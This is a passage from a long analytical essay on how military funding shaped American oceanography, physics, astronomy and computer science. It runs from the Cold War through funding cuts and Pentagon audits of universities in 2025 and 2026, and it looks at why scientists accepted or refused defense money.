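Oreskes argues that secrecy also held back the theory of plate tectonics. The Princeton geologist Harry Hess, who helped develop the theory, tried and failed to get key Navy data on the sea floor declassified. But the Navy's practical problems also led to discoveries. Its worry about sonar drew attention to the thermocline, the layer where the water temperature falls sharply with depth. The oceanographer Henry Stommel helped work out how deep currents circulate while trying to explain that layer.

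Oreskes concludes that Kevles was right about the abundance of good science and Forman was right about the loss of control. Her evidence is about oceanography and applies only partly to physics. For years oceanographers had one dominant patron with specific questions about the sea, while physicists had several patrons, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for particle research that had no obvious use.

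Some oceanographers did object. In the late 1930s, when Scripps was at its poorest, a group of conservative professors opposed taking Navy money because they feared that government funding would end scientists' independence, but they lost. In the early 1960s, scientists at Woods Hole demanded that the trustees remove a director they considered too responsive to the Navy. The trustees refused, and the rebels were driven out. So the discipline's acceptance partly reflected the views of its administrators and of the scientists who stayed.

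The objectors at Scripps were not a left-wing group opposed to the military, and their fear extended beyond the armed services. In 1970, when the National Science Foundation proposed to coordinate all the universities' ships, the laboratory directors resisted this civilian agency for much the same reason.

### Paying for theorists and students

Equipment costs were probably not the main reason for taking the money, because the agencies' grants did not go mostly to people who needed equipment. In its early years the Office of Naval Research supported botanists, psychologists and logicians, and logicians need little more than paper. It also paid for research on white dwarf stars and muscle biochemistry. In 1948, according to Knauss, it had more than a thousand projects at over 200 institutions on less than $30 million a year, so the average project cost less than $30,000. Its two largest oceanography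 contracts in 1949, with Scripps and Woods Hole, were worth $125,000 each.

The office supervised these projects loosely. Knauss was its only program officer for oceanography and had a wartime undergraduate degree in meteorology. He recalls that a laboratory director could move money between projects and had to send the Navy only a short report every quarter. These terms would have appealed to scientists whether their research was cheap or expensive. They may not have lasted, since the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky found that the office funded research this broadly only in its first few years.

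The cost of equipment also doesn't easily explain the funding of graduate students. Officials in the early Cold War saw trained physicists as a strategic resource, like rubber or tin. In 1950 the physicist Henry Smyth, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the country should stockpile scientific manpower. The commission was paying for people it expected to employ, and in 1953 three quarters of the physicists who finished doctorates with its support took jobs with it.

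The Atomic Energy Commission bought some accelerators to keep physicists satisfied. In 1948 its scientific advisers thought that physics needed only one machine in the billion-volt range, but the commission built two because it feared that choosing between the rival laboratories would hurt physicists' morale. Kaiser quotes a July 1951 memo that proposed building one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists eager to use one, on the assumption that five could keep a machine busy. That worked out to two new machines a year for as long as the international situation stayed the same.

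In the memo, the number of physicists determines the number of machines. The cost explanation reverses this, saying that physicists accepted a patron because they needed machines. Both can be true, since the physicists certainly wanted the accelerators. But the commission wanted a supply of physicists in case of war, and expensive equipment was a way to keep those physicists.

### Why a military patron?

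The cost of equipment explains why physicists needed government money. In 1959 President Eisenhower asked Congress for $100 million to build a two-mile accelerator at Stanford University, nearly thirty times the National Science Foundation's entire budget in the year of its first grants. No university or private donor could have built the accelerator, though donors could pay for smaller things. The Michigan Memorial–Phoenix Project, a privately funded foundation, supported Donald Glaser's invention of the bubble chamber, which makes the tracks of particles visible (*Cold War science*, Physics Today, 2016).

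But equipment costs don't explain why the government acted through its military and nuclear weapons agencies. Bush's plan would have put the same research under a civilian foundation. In 1954 European governments founded CERN to build accelerators, and its founding convention ruled out work for military purposes. Japanese physicists also needed expensive machines, but their institutions took a very different view of the military. In American oceanography, the National Science Foundation had replaced the Navy as the main funder by about 1970, when Congress was restricting military support for basic research, even though ships had not become any cheaper.

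The timing of the Cold War explains more than the cost of equipment does. The Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission were already making grants while Congress was still arguing about a civilian foundation, and the Korean War then gave them far more money. Many physicists also agreed with the purpose of the grants. The Yale physicists Phelps and Pollard wrote in *Physics, physicists and security* in the 1950s that scientists, like soldiers, politicians and ordinary citizens, had come to associate scientific progress with the country's security. Physicists who believed this had little reason to refuse the money, whatever their equipment cost.

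National security arguments also persuaded Congress to spend on physics when no military agency was involved. In 1989 Congress approved the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator in Texas with no military use that the Energy Department would build for $5.9 billion. The Soviet Union collapsed two years later, and in 1993 the House killed the project, whose estimated cost had risen sharply. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have been willing to keep funding it if the United States had still faced a rival superpower and the machine had strengthened national security.

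## Does having another funder make refusal easier?

Astronomers need expensive instruments as much as particle physicists do, yet they take very little defense money. NASA supplied 72.5 percent of their federal research money in 2024, or about $524 million. For the most part, American astronomers took military money when the armed services offered it, and needed less of it once NASA was paying. This history suggests that they take little defense money now because they need less of it, rather than because another funder has made it easier to refuse.

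### Donors, rockets and NASA

Before 1940, American astronomers got their big telescopes from rich donors, so they could have expensive equipment without government funding, let alone military funding. Lankford and Slavings (1996), in *The Industrialization of American Astronomy, 1880–1940*, call prewar astronomy the biggest of the sciences "in the age of little science". James Lick left $700,000 for a telescope, and Charles Yerkes paid for a larger one for the University of Chicago. In 1928 a Rockefeller fund promised $6 million for the 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain in California, well over the National Science Foundation's entire budget in 1952.

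But donors paid mostly for optical telescopes, and the new branches of astronomy that opened after the war needed rockets and radio dishes. Between 1946 and 1952, the Army fired more than 60 captured German V-2 missiles in New Mexico with scientific instruments on board. According to DeVorkin's history of the program, *Science With A Vengeance*, the missile largely determined what researchers studied. They studied the upper atmosphere because ballistic missiles fly through it, and they also studied cosmic rays and the sun's ultraviolet light. Most worked in military laboratories or military-funded university laboratories, and few were astronomers. The astronomer Jesse Greenstein built an instrument for a V-2 flight in 1947, but the instrument failed, and he went back to telescopes on the ground.

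The armed services paid for other new branches of astronomy too. The Air Force funded the 1962 rocket flight on which Riccardo Giacconi's group, looking for X-rays from the Moon, found the first known X-ray source outside the solar system. The Navy paid for the radio observatory that Caltech built in the late 1950s, while Caltech's optical astronomers used the Palomar telescope, thanks to the Rockefeller money. Even within one university, astronomers' patrons depended on who was willing to pay for their instruments.

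In 1958 the government founded NASA as a civilian agency and moved whole teams into it, including the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and much of the Navy group that had been building the Vanguard satellite. These people stopped working for the military without refusing its money. According to Physics Today's *National observatories contention continues*, an unwritten agreement left ground telescopes to the National Science Foundation and space telescopes to NASA until the late 1970s. Then NASA also began to pay for some ground telescopes.

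### Reservations without refusal

Some leading astronomers had doubts about government money after the war, including Harlow Shapley, who directed Harvard's observatory, and Otto Struve, who directed Yerkes. *The Impacts of Military, Industrial, and Private Support on Modern Astronomy*, a conference abstract, argues that the two would have preferred to return to prewar optical astronomy and to "themes over which they could exert personal control". According to the abstract, tools from the military instead led astronomers into radio, X-ray, gamma-ray and infrared work that neither man could have imagined.

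This objection resembles that of the conservative professors at Scripps, who feared for their independence under any government patron. Shapley was also a prominent critic of Cold War policy, so politics may have played a part. The doubters did not stop their colleagues from taking the money.

There is little evidence that American astronomers have turned down money because it came from the military. Their professional society has not barred members from accepting it, whereas astronomers in Japan have openly debated whether to refuse it. NASA's money probably made it easier for American astronomers to refuse military money, but it also left them few occasions to do so, so we can't tell from the budget how many would have refused.

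### What the military still supplies

The defense share also leaves out a good deal of military help that arrives as technology rather than grants. After the war, Gerard Kuiper adapted military technology to make infrared detectors for telescopes and used them to discover carbon dioxide in the atmosphere of Mars, according to Benningfield (2020). In 1967, American satellites watching for secret nuclear tests recorded the first known gamma-ray bursts, though scientists at Los Alamos did not publish the discovery until 1973. In 2012, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, gave NASA two unused telescopes with mirrors the size of Hubble's. NASA built the Roman Space Telescope around one of them.

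Adaptive optics, which corrects the blur caused by the atmosphere, passed back and forth between astronomers and the military. The astronomer Horace Babcock proposed it in 1953. A sensor would measure how the air distorted the light of a known star, and a mirror would change shape many times a second to cancel the distortion. The technology of the day wasn't good enough, but in the 1970s the Defense Department got it to work because it wanted sharp pictures of Soviet satellites.

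Adaptive optics needs a bright star close to the target, and most targets don't have one. In the 1980s, military researchers worked in secret on making an artificial star by shining a laser into the upper atmosphere. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, published the same idea in 1985. The Defense Department declassified much of its work in 1991, and many of the world's largest telescopes now use laser stars. Astronomers benefited without applying for defense grants, but the secrecy had delayed them by several years.

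Scientists who avoid defense money can still face military restrictions. The Air Force paid to develop Pan-STARRS, a survey telescope in Hawaii, and for a time required astronomers to blank out satellite streaks on its images as a condition of the money. But the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department paid for, has a similar rule. It holds back its full images for at least 80 hours so that nobody can use them to track secret satellites.

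### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress tried to move university research from the military to civilian agencies all at once. Mike Mansfield, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, thought the Defense Department had too large a role in academic science and the National Science Foundation should take over much of it. He added a section to the bill that authorized military purchases for fiscal 1970. The section forbade the department to spend the money on any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The bill became law that November.

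The Defense Department then had to review its own research. It went through several thousand projects and concluded that only about 4 percent, worth a little under $9 million a year, failed the test. The department was judging itself, so it seems more likely that officials were generous to projects they wanted to keep than that nearly all of the research had a direct military use, including much that professors regarded as pure science. A year later Congress loosened the rule, so that a project needed only a potential relationship to a military function, in the opinion of the secretary of defense.

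The strict rule was short-lived and directly ended few projects, but it made officials cautious about paying for research that they would have trouble defending to Congress. In 1972 ARPA handed its materials research laboratories, at about a dozen universities, to the National Science Foundation. The Haystack radio telescope in Massachusetts, which the Air Force had built, passed to a civilian group of universities in 1970, and the Air Force's solar observatory at Sacramento Peak in New Mexico went to the National Science Foundation in 1976.

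The Air Force transferred the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to the foundation on October 1, 1969. The amendment often gets credit for this transfer as well, but it became law several weeks later. The military was already withdrawing from some of this research, and the amendment sped up the withdrawal.

Civilian agencies replaced at least some of the lost defense money. The large facilities mostly survived under new owners. The National Science Foundation's budget grew from about $440 million in fiscal 1970 to about $620 million in 1972, partly so that it could pick up work that other agencies were dropping. That increase was about 20 times the $9 million in defense research that had formally failed the Mansfield Amendment's test of military relevance.

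It did not replace all the lost defense money, though. After inflation, Defense Department support for university research fell by roughly half between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Other agencies were also shrinking. Total federal research and development spending fell from $95.2 billion in 1967 to $70.9 billion in 1975, in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*. Much of that drop came from the end of the Apollo program, not from the Mansfield Amendment. Still, a physicist who lost a Navy grant in 1971 was looking for another one while federal research funding was falling.

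The episode shows that dependence on defense money can end without scientists refusing it, if a civilian agency has the authority and budget to take over. Congress made the decision and scientists had little say. Researchers who had been happy with Navy funding had to look elsewhere, along with those who had not.

### Civilian money shrinks in 2025 and 2026

If scientists avoid military money only when they have another funder, they should turn to it when civilian money runs short. Recent funding in the United States offers a test of this. In 2025 the National Science Foundation made 25 percent fewer new research awards than in earlier years, and the National Institutes of Health made 8.6 percent fewer, according to SciPinion's *The State of Science Funding in 2026*. Part of the decline is because the agencies now pay more grants as a lump sum at the start instead of year by year, so the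 same budget covers fewer new projects.

Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration proposed for fiscal 2026, but scientists did not get all the money Congress approved. The National Science Foundation has withheld more than $1 billion, according to the New York Times article *How Trump Is Dismantling America's Scientific Research Machine* (Flavelle et al., 2026). A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 had already slowed the agency's grants.

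*Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reported that the foundation put new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on hold on April 9, 2026. The foundation's award office normally finished a grant in about ten days, but proposals from these four universities and their collaborators had waited an average of 91. The four had received 218 new grants in 2024 but only 13 in fiscal 2026 by the time the article appeared in late May. About 85 percent of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering, the fields most likely to interest the Defense Department. The foundation lifted the formal hold on three of the universities on May 28 and has released a few of the grants.

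The fiscal 2027 budget is still undecided. The House's spending bills would cut the National Science Foundation by 20 percent and NASA's science programs by 17 percent, while the Senate's would raise both slightly, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). Current funding runs out on December 11.

Astronomers have the most to fear from the House version because they rely so heavily on one agency. If the 17 percent cut fell evenly on university astronomy, it would take away about $89 million a year, more than three times what astronomers spent in defense money in 2024. This has happened before on a smaller scale. *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the American space movement, describes how space scientists prospered and suffered with NASA's budget, and how the agency protected the Space Shuttle when money was tight. A rich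 civilian funder spares a discipline from depending on the military, but the discipline still depends on that funder.

In the summer of 2026, the American Institute of Physics surveyed more than 2,000 members of its affiliated societies, and 19 percent said policy changes had taken away funding for something they had planned (McKenzie 2026, *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists*). People who had lost a grant may have been more likely to respond, so the true figure could be lower.

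### Are scientists turning to the military?

There is little direct evidence that researchers are turning to defense agencies because of cuts to civilian funding. The best evidence would be a rise in applications to the Navy, Army and Air Force research offices, but unlike the National Science Foundation, these offices don't routinely publish how many they receive. Spending figures lag by years because universities spend grants long after winning them, so the large increase in defense-funded research at the University of Texas at Austin in fiscal 2025 probably reflects awards from before the cuts.

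Even if many scientists wanted to switch, the Defense Department couldn't take them all. A 20 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, whose budget is $8.8 billion, would remove about $1.8 billion. That is nearly three quarters of the department's basic research budget, which the administration also wants to cut. The department's laboratories lost a significant share of their staff in 2025, according to Flavelle and colleagues, and the Pentagon warned in a report that vacancies were hard to fill. Preliminary figures from NCSES show that the department's total research and development spending fell 4.6 percent in fiscal 2025, compared with 2.4 percent at the National Science Foundation.

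University administrators don't seem to be pushing everyone toward the Pentagon. UC Davis, for example, advises researchers facing unstable federal funding to seek money from foundations, companies, state programs and philanthropists. These funders can sustain a small field, as they do with much of AI alignment research, but they could not replace the National Science Foundation.

In biomedical research, money from a civilian funder may move to the military. In September 2026 Democrats in Congress publicized an agreement that lets the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department transfer funds between them to develop drugs and vaccines against pandemic flu and against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The senior Democrats on the House and Senate appropriations committees say the department wants to "siphon" billions of dollars meant for biomedical research, according to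 Law360's *Lawmakers Say DOD To Divert NIH Funds For Defense Budget*. Donovan (2026), in *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds*, argues that the agreement puts no effective limit on the amounts. Donovan works for an advocacy group that opposes the deal, and it isn't clear how much money will actually move. But if the critics are right, some biologists who have only dealt with a health agency may find that their alternative funder has become a defense funder.

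### New conditions on defense money

Scientists who apply to the Defense Department now face closer checks of their foreign connections. Reviewers must compare applicants with 13 federal lists of barred organizations, up from four in 2025, according to *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, a guide to the March 2026 rules by the law firm Hogan Lovells. A university may not use the department's basic research money to collaborate with anyone on the lists, or to use their equipment. If an applicant has published with someone at a listed institution, the department may require steps to reduce the risk before it pays.

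The rules did loosen in one respect, since reviewers now concentrate on the past five years instead of ten. Under the Defense Department's text, co-authorship alone is also not enough to deny funding. The burden will still vary by discipline, because a logician can easily list a handful of co-authors, whereas an astronomer or particle physicist may have signed papers with hundreds of people and not know where some of them work.

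The department went further on August 17, 2026, when it ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties within two weeks, with their funding at stake. In July it had updated its list of suspect institutions to 130, most of them Chinese and a few Iranian or Russian. The department did not name the 30 universities, but an official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*).

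Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said the council had helped the government draw up the first version of the list, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She worried that the department would hold universities responsible for partnerships that predated the list.

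The department announced on October 19 that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships and had taken more than 80 steps to end them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the 80 programs as Chinese "propaganda cells" and credited the department's "leverage" over universities, according to Custer (2026), in *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success*. But the Washington Post read 17 of the universities' letters and found that many universities had already planned to end the programs, or said that the partnerships didn't involve sensitive technology.

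Defense money does give Congress leverage over universities, however. When Congress earlier barred defense money from universities that hosted Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centers, nearly all of those universities closed their institutes. No partnership with a Chinese university is worth nearly as much as what Johns Hopkins gets from the Defense Department.

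The audits also covered the whole university, not just the laboratories with defense grants. A chemist who had never taken Pentagon money could lose a Chinese collaborator because engineers at the same university had taken it. Refusing defense money does not protect individual researchers from conditions the military attaches to their institution.

Six of the 17 universities whose letters the Post read said they planned to keep at least some of their Chinese ties. The department says it will continue to assess universities that retain problematic relationships, and its research chief, Emil Michael, has warned that those that fall short will lose taxpayers' support, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Those six may therefore have to choose between their Chinese partners and their defense money.

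## Why did computer science grow up on military money?

Computer science did not yet exist as a discipline when military money arrived, whereas American physicists and astronomers already had university departments and settled research goals. The armed services paid for many of the first computers, and ARPA then built up the laboratories that trained the first generations of professors. A young computer scientist in 1970 had no earlier civilian version of the field to look back to.

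### The first computers

The Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, which started running at the University of Pennsylvania in late 1945. Its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The government supplied roughly three quarters of the money in computing until about 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for the field. Staff of the Office of Naval Research helped found the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, in 1947. In 1949, MIT's Whirlwind computer alone took up nearly 65 percent of that office's budget for mathematics research.

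Artificial intelligence had a less military start. In 1955 four researchers, including one from Bell Laboratories and one from IBM, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and it gave them $7,500. But grants of that size could not support a laboratory, and IBM lost interest in AI around 1960. Meanwhile, the Air Force was funding AI research at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon helped write a program that proved theorems in logic. In 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at MIT with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, all provided by the Research Laboratory of Electronics, which the armed services had funded since the war.

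In the neighboring field of telecommunications, AT&T did have the money for research. It did most of the country's telecommunications research for civilian purposes, and the Cold War had little influence on it.

### ARPA's computing office

According to Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962 as a step toward a flexible system of military command and control, the communications and computers through which commanders direct their forces. The first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, cared more about changing how people used computers. He pushed time-sharing, which let many people work on one machine at once, each as if they had it to themselves.

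Licklider pursued both aims through Project MAC at MIT, one of the office's first big efforts. According to DARPA, the project was part of a general command-and-control research program but aimed at a new level of interaction between people and computers. ARPA spent $25 million on it between 1963 and 1970. About a third of the project's annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives.

The office's total budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. Most of its AI money went to MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and the nearby Stanford Research Institute. Newell, who had moved to Carnegie, later wrote that nothing like this support had been "in our wildest imaginings".

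Supervision was light. A program manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA, and did not send proposals out for peer review. Many managers were academics on a two-year leave. The office wanted to fund teams, and Robert Taylor, who ran it in the late 1960s, could not remember ever funding an individual's research. For the first 10 to 15 years, according to the National Research Council, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their laboratories' work as essentially free of immediate applications. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes the office's attitude in the 1960s as a belief that whatever was good for the nation would be good for DARPA.

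Multi-year contracts let graduate students count on funding until they finished their doctorates. The ARPA office also held annual meetings for its researchers and separate ones for their students. At these meetings, people who later taught computer science elsewhere met their colleagues and learned what counted as a good problem.

The civilian alternative to military funding was small. The National Science Foundation had divisions for physics, chemistry and biology, but none for computing. It set up its first computing program in 1962, inside its mathematics division. In 1967 its new computing office had $12.8 million, of which $11.3 million went to campus computer services, mostly for scientists in other fields. That left at most $1.5 million for research, a tenth of what ARPA's office had in 1965.

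A physicist who disliked the Navy could apply to a civilian agency with a physics program, but a computer scientist seeking civilian money often had to describe the research as mathematics. Stanford and Carnegie founded their computer science departments in 1965 and MIT in 1968. By then, ARPA had been funding computing at all three for several years.

The order of events also makes it harder to say how military money changed the discipline. Forman could compare postwar physicists with prewar ones to argue that they had drifted away from fundamental questions, but computer science has no prewar period to use for such a comparison.

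### Targets and deadlines

ARPA's terms tightened from 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the computing office, set up a formal AI program with its own budget line, which brought more scrutiny and demands for interim reports. The Mansfield Amendment then required defense-funded research to have a direct military purpose. The office's computer research was at first all classified as basic (6.1), but by the early 1970s applied research (6.2) made up more than half of its budget.

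A program on speech shows what the change meant for researchers. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but the program's advisers settled on 1,000, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had decided beforehand exactly how to test the systems, and DARPA's managers and the researchers disagreed about the result. The agency canceled the planned second phase. When it returned to speech in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

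In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The program had three military applications: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60 percent of the money went to industry. The program's managers struggled to run it and tried at least eight management schemes, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the program.

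The table uses the National Research Council's figures for all federal spending on AI research, including research by companies.

| Type of AI research | Federal money, 1984 ($ millions) | Defense Department's part | Federal money, 1988 ($ millions) | Defense Department's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44.1 | 73% | 86.0 | 59% |
| Applied | 61.5 | 92% | 188.0 | 95% |
| Total | 105.6 | 84% | 274.0 | 84% |

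By 1988, civilian agencies were paying for more of the basic research, but the Defense Department's share of the total had not changed. The closer supervision annoyed the founders of the field but doesn't seem to have driven many of them away, so ARPA's early generosity can't be the whole reason computer scientists took the money. By the 1980s, they also had laboratories and students to support.

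The cost of computers cannot explain why computer science grew up on military money. The National Science Foundation had committed $66 million to university computing centers by 1970, so a civilian agency was already buying machines. The leading laboratories wanted more power than a campus center could offer, and ARPA paid for it. But desktop workstations later made computing far cheaper, and the defense share of computer science funding was still 44 percent in 2024.

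### "Basic research" and the Stanford contracts

Many researchers who take defense money justify it by saying that their work is basic. They say they have no weapon in mind, choose their own methods, and publish the results for anyone to use, so the funder's motives are not their concern.

A group at Stanford tested the claim in 1971, during the campus protests over Vietnam. They examined every Defense Department contract active at the university on February 9 of that year. Research accounted for 96 of the contracts and $12.6 million, and development for another 15 and $1.5 million. They compared the university's description of each project with the one in the department's files. Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers, two members of the group, published the results in *Science* in 1974, in an article reprinted on the website Science and Revolution.

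The two sets of descriptions often differed greatly. One contract, "Fundamental Investigation of Amorphous Semiconductors and Transition Metal Oxides", paid for research on how disordered materials give off electrons when light hits them. In its file, the Army called this process crucial to night-viewing devices. The professor in charge, W. Spicer, replied that "absolutely no connection can be made" between the two. He later explained that the materials in the study were too different from the ones in such devices, and that Army money was no more likely to help night vision than a civilian agency's. John Dawson, the chief scientist of the Army Research Office, said that "basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder." He could see why Spicer disliked the description but thought there was a connection.

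The department replied that such differences were to be expected. Its brochures did not ask professors to describe the military relevance of their proposals, while its staff wrote statements of relevance to screen projects. It conceded that the Mansfield Amendment had partly caused the differences. Officials under pressure from Congress had a reason to exaggerate a project's usefulness, so the files alone don't prove that Spicer was wrong.

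The selection process is better evidence. A proposal needed approval from both independent scientists, who judged its merit, and military laboratories, which judged whether it would help their own work. Since the department received between four and ten proposals for each one it could fund, it did not need to tell anyone what to study. Professors could propose whatever interested them, and the department would still end up with projects that suited its needs.

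Sometimes the military didn't care about the scientific result. The Navy paid for a superconducting accelerator at Stanford, although most of the physics done with it had no apparent military use. A Navy official told the Senate that the Navy was interested in the accelerator's large refrigerator, which might lead to better radar and electronic warfare equipment.

The linguist Noam Chomsky, who worked in MIT's military-funded electronics laboratory, remembered things differently in a 2016 conversation. He said that "the military didn't care what you were doing" and that the Pentagon was a convenient way for taxpayers to fund the high-technology industry. His account fits Project MAC fairly well. The Stanford examples come mostly from engineering and physics, after the rules had tightened, so both accounts may be right about their own time and place. But Glantz and Albers found that most of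 the Stanford contracts dated from before the Mansfield Amendment and already met its test of military relevance, which counts against the idea that this relevance was invented for Congress.

They also quote a 1972 news report in *Science* on why the department didn't require scientists to state the military uses of their research. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, explained that the department might lose top talent if it did. If Laird was right, some professors accepted the money only because they didn't have to state those uses.

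### Reading 16 years of funding calls

Half a century later, the military purpose is often printed in the call for proposals. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) started with 46,175 calls from a federal grants website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then only the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents. They made these searchable, grouped near-identical titles to find programs that recur every year, and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by the words that tend to appear together. They then chose documents to read closely.

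Calls for research labeled as basic often mentioned the battlefield. The Army asked historically Black colleges and universities for research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and said it could support "field artillery targeting". Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship is named after the man who wanted a civilian foundation to pay for basic research. Its 2024 call invited "blue sky" ideas, but its aims included new military capabilities and students trained for the defense workforce.

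Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative, and they don't say what proportion of basic research calls contain such language. They openly criticize military funding, though one of them, Gururaja, discloses that it partly supports his work. A call shows what officials hoped for, but the researchers who won the money may have done something else. A program officer might add a line about artillery to justify the budget and then fund a study of how light scatters.

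The finding is unsurprising, since the definition of 6.1 requires a link to long-term national security needs. But it weakens one defense, which Spicer could use in 1971, that night vision was the Army's idea and had never been part of the proposal. That defense is harder to make for an applicant who has read the lidar call and knows what the Army has in mind.

The calls also suggest that influence runs in both directions, since techniques appeared in them shortly after becoming fashionable among academics. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. Within a few years, officials were treating it as inevitable.

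Universities decide for themselves what counts as weapons research, and sometimes they define it narrowly. Carnegie Mellon, which got 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department according to a 2023 presentation, has distinguished weapons research from other military research. It did not count Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

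### Kuipers and Bryson

Benjamin Kuipers, a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, then studied AI at MIT under Minsky and wrote a thesis on cognitive maps, the mental pictures people use to find their way around. A DARPA grant paid for another year of research in 1977 and 1978. During that year, according to the University of Michigan's *Benjamin Kuipers*, he discovered that the main interest in his maps came from military agencies that wanted smarter cruise missiles. He decided he did not want his life's work to contribute to war.

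He has since refused all military money, including money for research he considers harmless or good. He told Trinity News, an Irish student newspaper, that his refusal was a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful." He doesn't condemn colleagues who accept. He wants to show that a computer scientist can succeed without military money, as he did, chairing the computer science department at the University of Texas and then becoming a professor at Michigan. But one career can't show how hard this would be for most people, and his began in a laboratory that ARPA had helped to build.

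Joanna Bryson's blog post *Why I took military funding* gives the best-argued case for accepting military money, and it doesn't rely on the "basic research" label, which she calls a myth. Bryson, an AI researcher, had earlier taken a job in England largely because she was unwilling to work on battlefield robots, which she says were all that American agencies would fund in her area between 2000 and 2002. In 2008 the Air Force invited her to study how cultures vary. She accepted because the money would improve the use of computer simulations in social science, and because she thought American planners' ignorance of other cultures had cost many Afghan and Iraqi lives.

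While Bryson was deciding, an acquaintance asked how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson answered that she already published all her code online and had no idea who used it. The acquaintance said angrily that this was why her own field was the evolution of language, which nobody could use for good or bad, but Bryson's proposal to the Air Force was based on her research into that subject.

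An astrophysicist interviewed in Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* made the same point about publication, saying that once a paper is public, "the military can take whatever it wants." If so, refusing defense money does not keep published results from the military, while research done with that money is available to everyone else too. ARPA's early grants did benefit people outside the military. Two students who worked on the ARPA-funded Project MAC came up with the idea for the spreadsheet, and researchers frustrated with the project's operating system wrote Unix.

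The weakness of the argument is that the funder still affects which results exist to be published. Project Hindsight, a 1966 Defense Department study that Glantz and Albers cite, supports this objection. Its staff traced the scientific and technical advances behind each component of the weapons systems they studied. They concluded that research produced useful advances for weapons much more efficiently when the department or its contractors funded and managed it. The department had an interest in that conclusion, but if it is even roughly correct, open publication does not serve everyone equally, and a scientist who switches to a civilian funder makes a small difference to what the military gets.

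The benefit to the military can take decades to appear. In 1990 and 1991 the armed forces used an AI program called DART to plan the movement of troops and equipment for the Gulf War. According to the National Research Council, a former ARPA director said DART alone justified everything the agency had spent on AI. That spending included the 1960s grants to McCarthy, Minsky and Newell, who had seen no immediate application for their research.

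## When have physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians refused?

Benjamin Kuipers refused defense money on his own and for his whole career. Groups of physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians have usually refused only one weapons program or one kind of work, which left them free to take other defense grants.

### MIT and Stanford in 1969

In December 1968, 50 senior professors at MIT, including the heads of the physics, chemistry and biology departments, asked their colleagues to stop research for one day on March 4, 1969. Physics graduate students had started the plan, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. The professors wrote that the government's actions in Vietnam had shaken their confidence in its judgment. They opposed a planned anti-ballistic missile system, a larger nuclear arsenal, and chemical and biological weapons, and wanted scientists to apply their research to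 environmental and social problems instead. The stoppage led to the creation of an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the professors' statement became its *Founding Document* (1968).

The stoppage did not commit anyone to giving up a grant, but it drew attention to two large laboratories that MIT ran for the government, Lincoln Laboratory and the Instrumentation Laboratory. The Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missiles. At its peak it had more than 2,000 employees, half of them working on NASA contracts, according to *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that the laboratory got about $27 million a year, half its budget, from the Pentagon.

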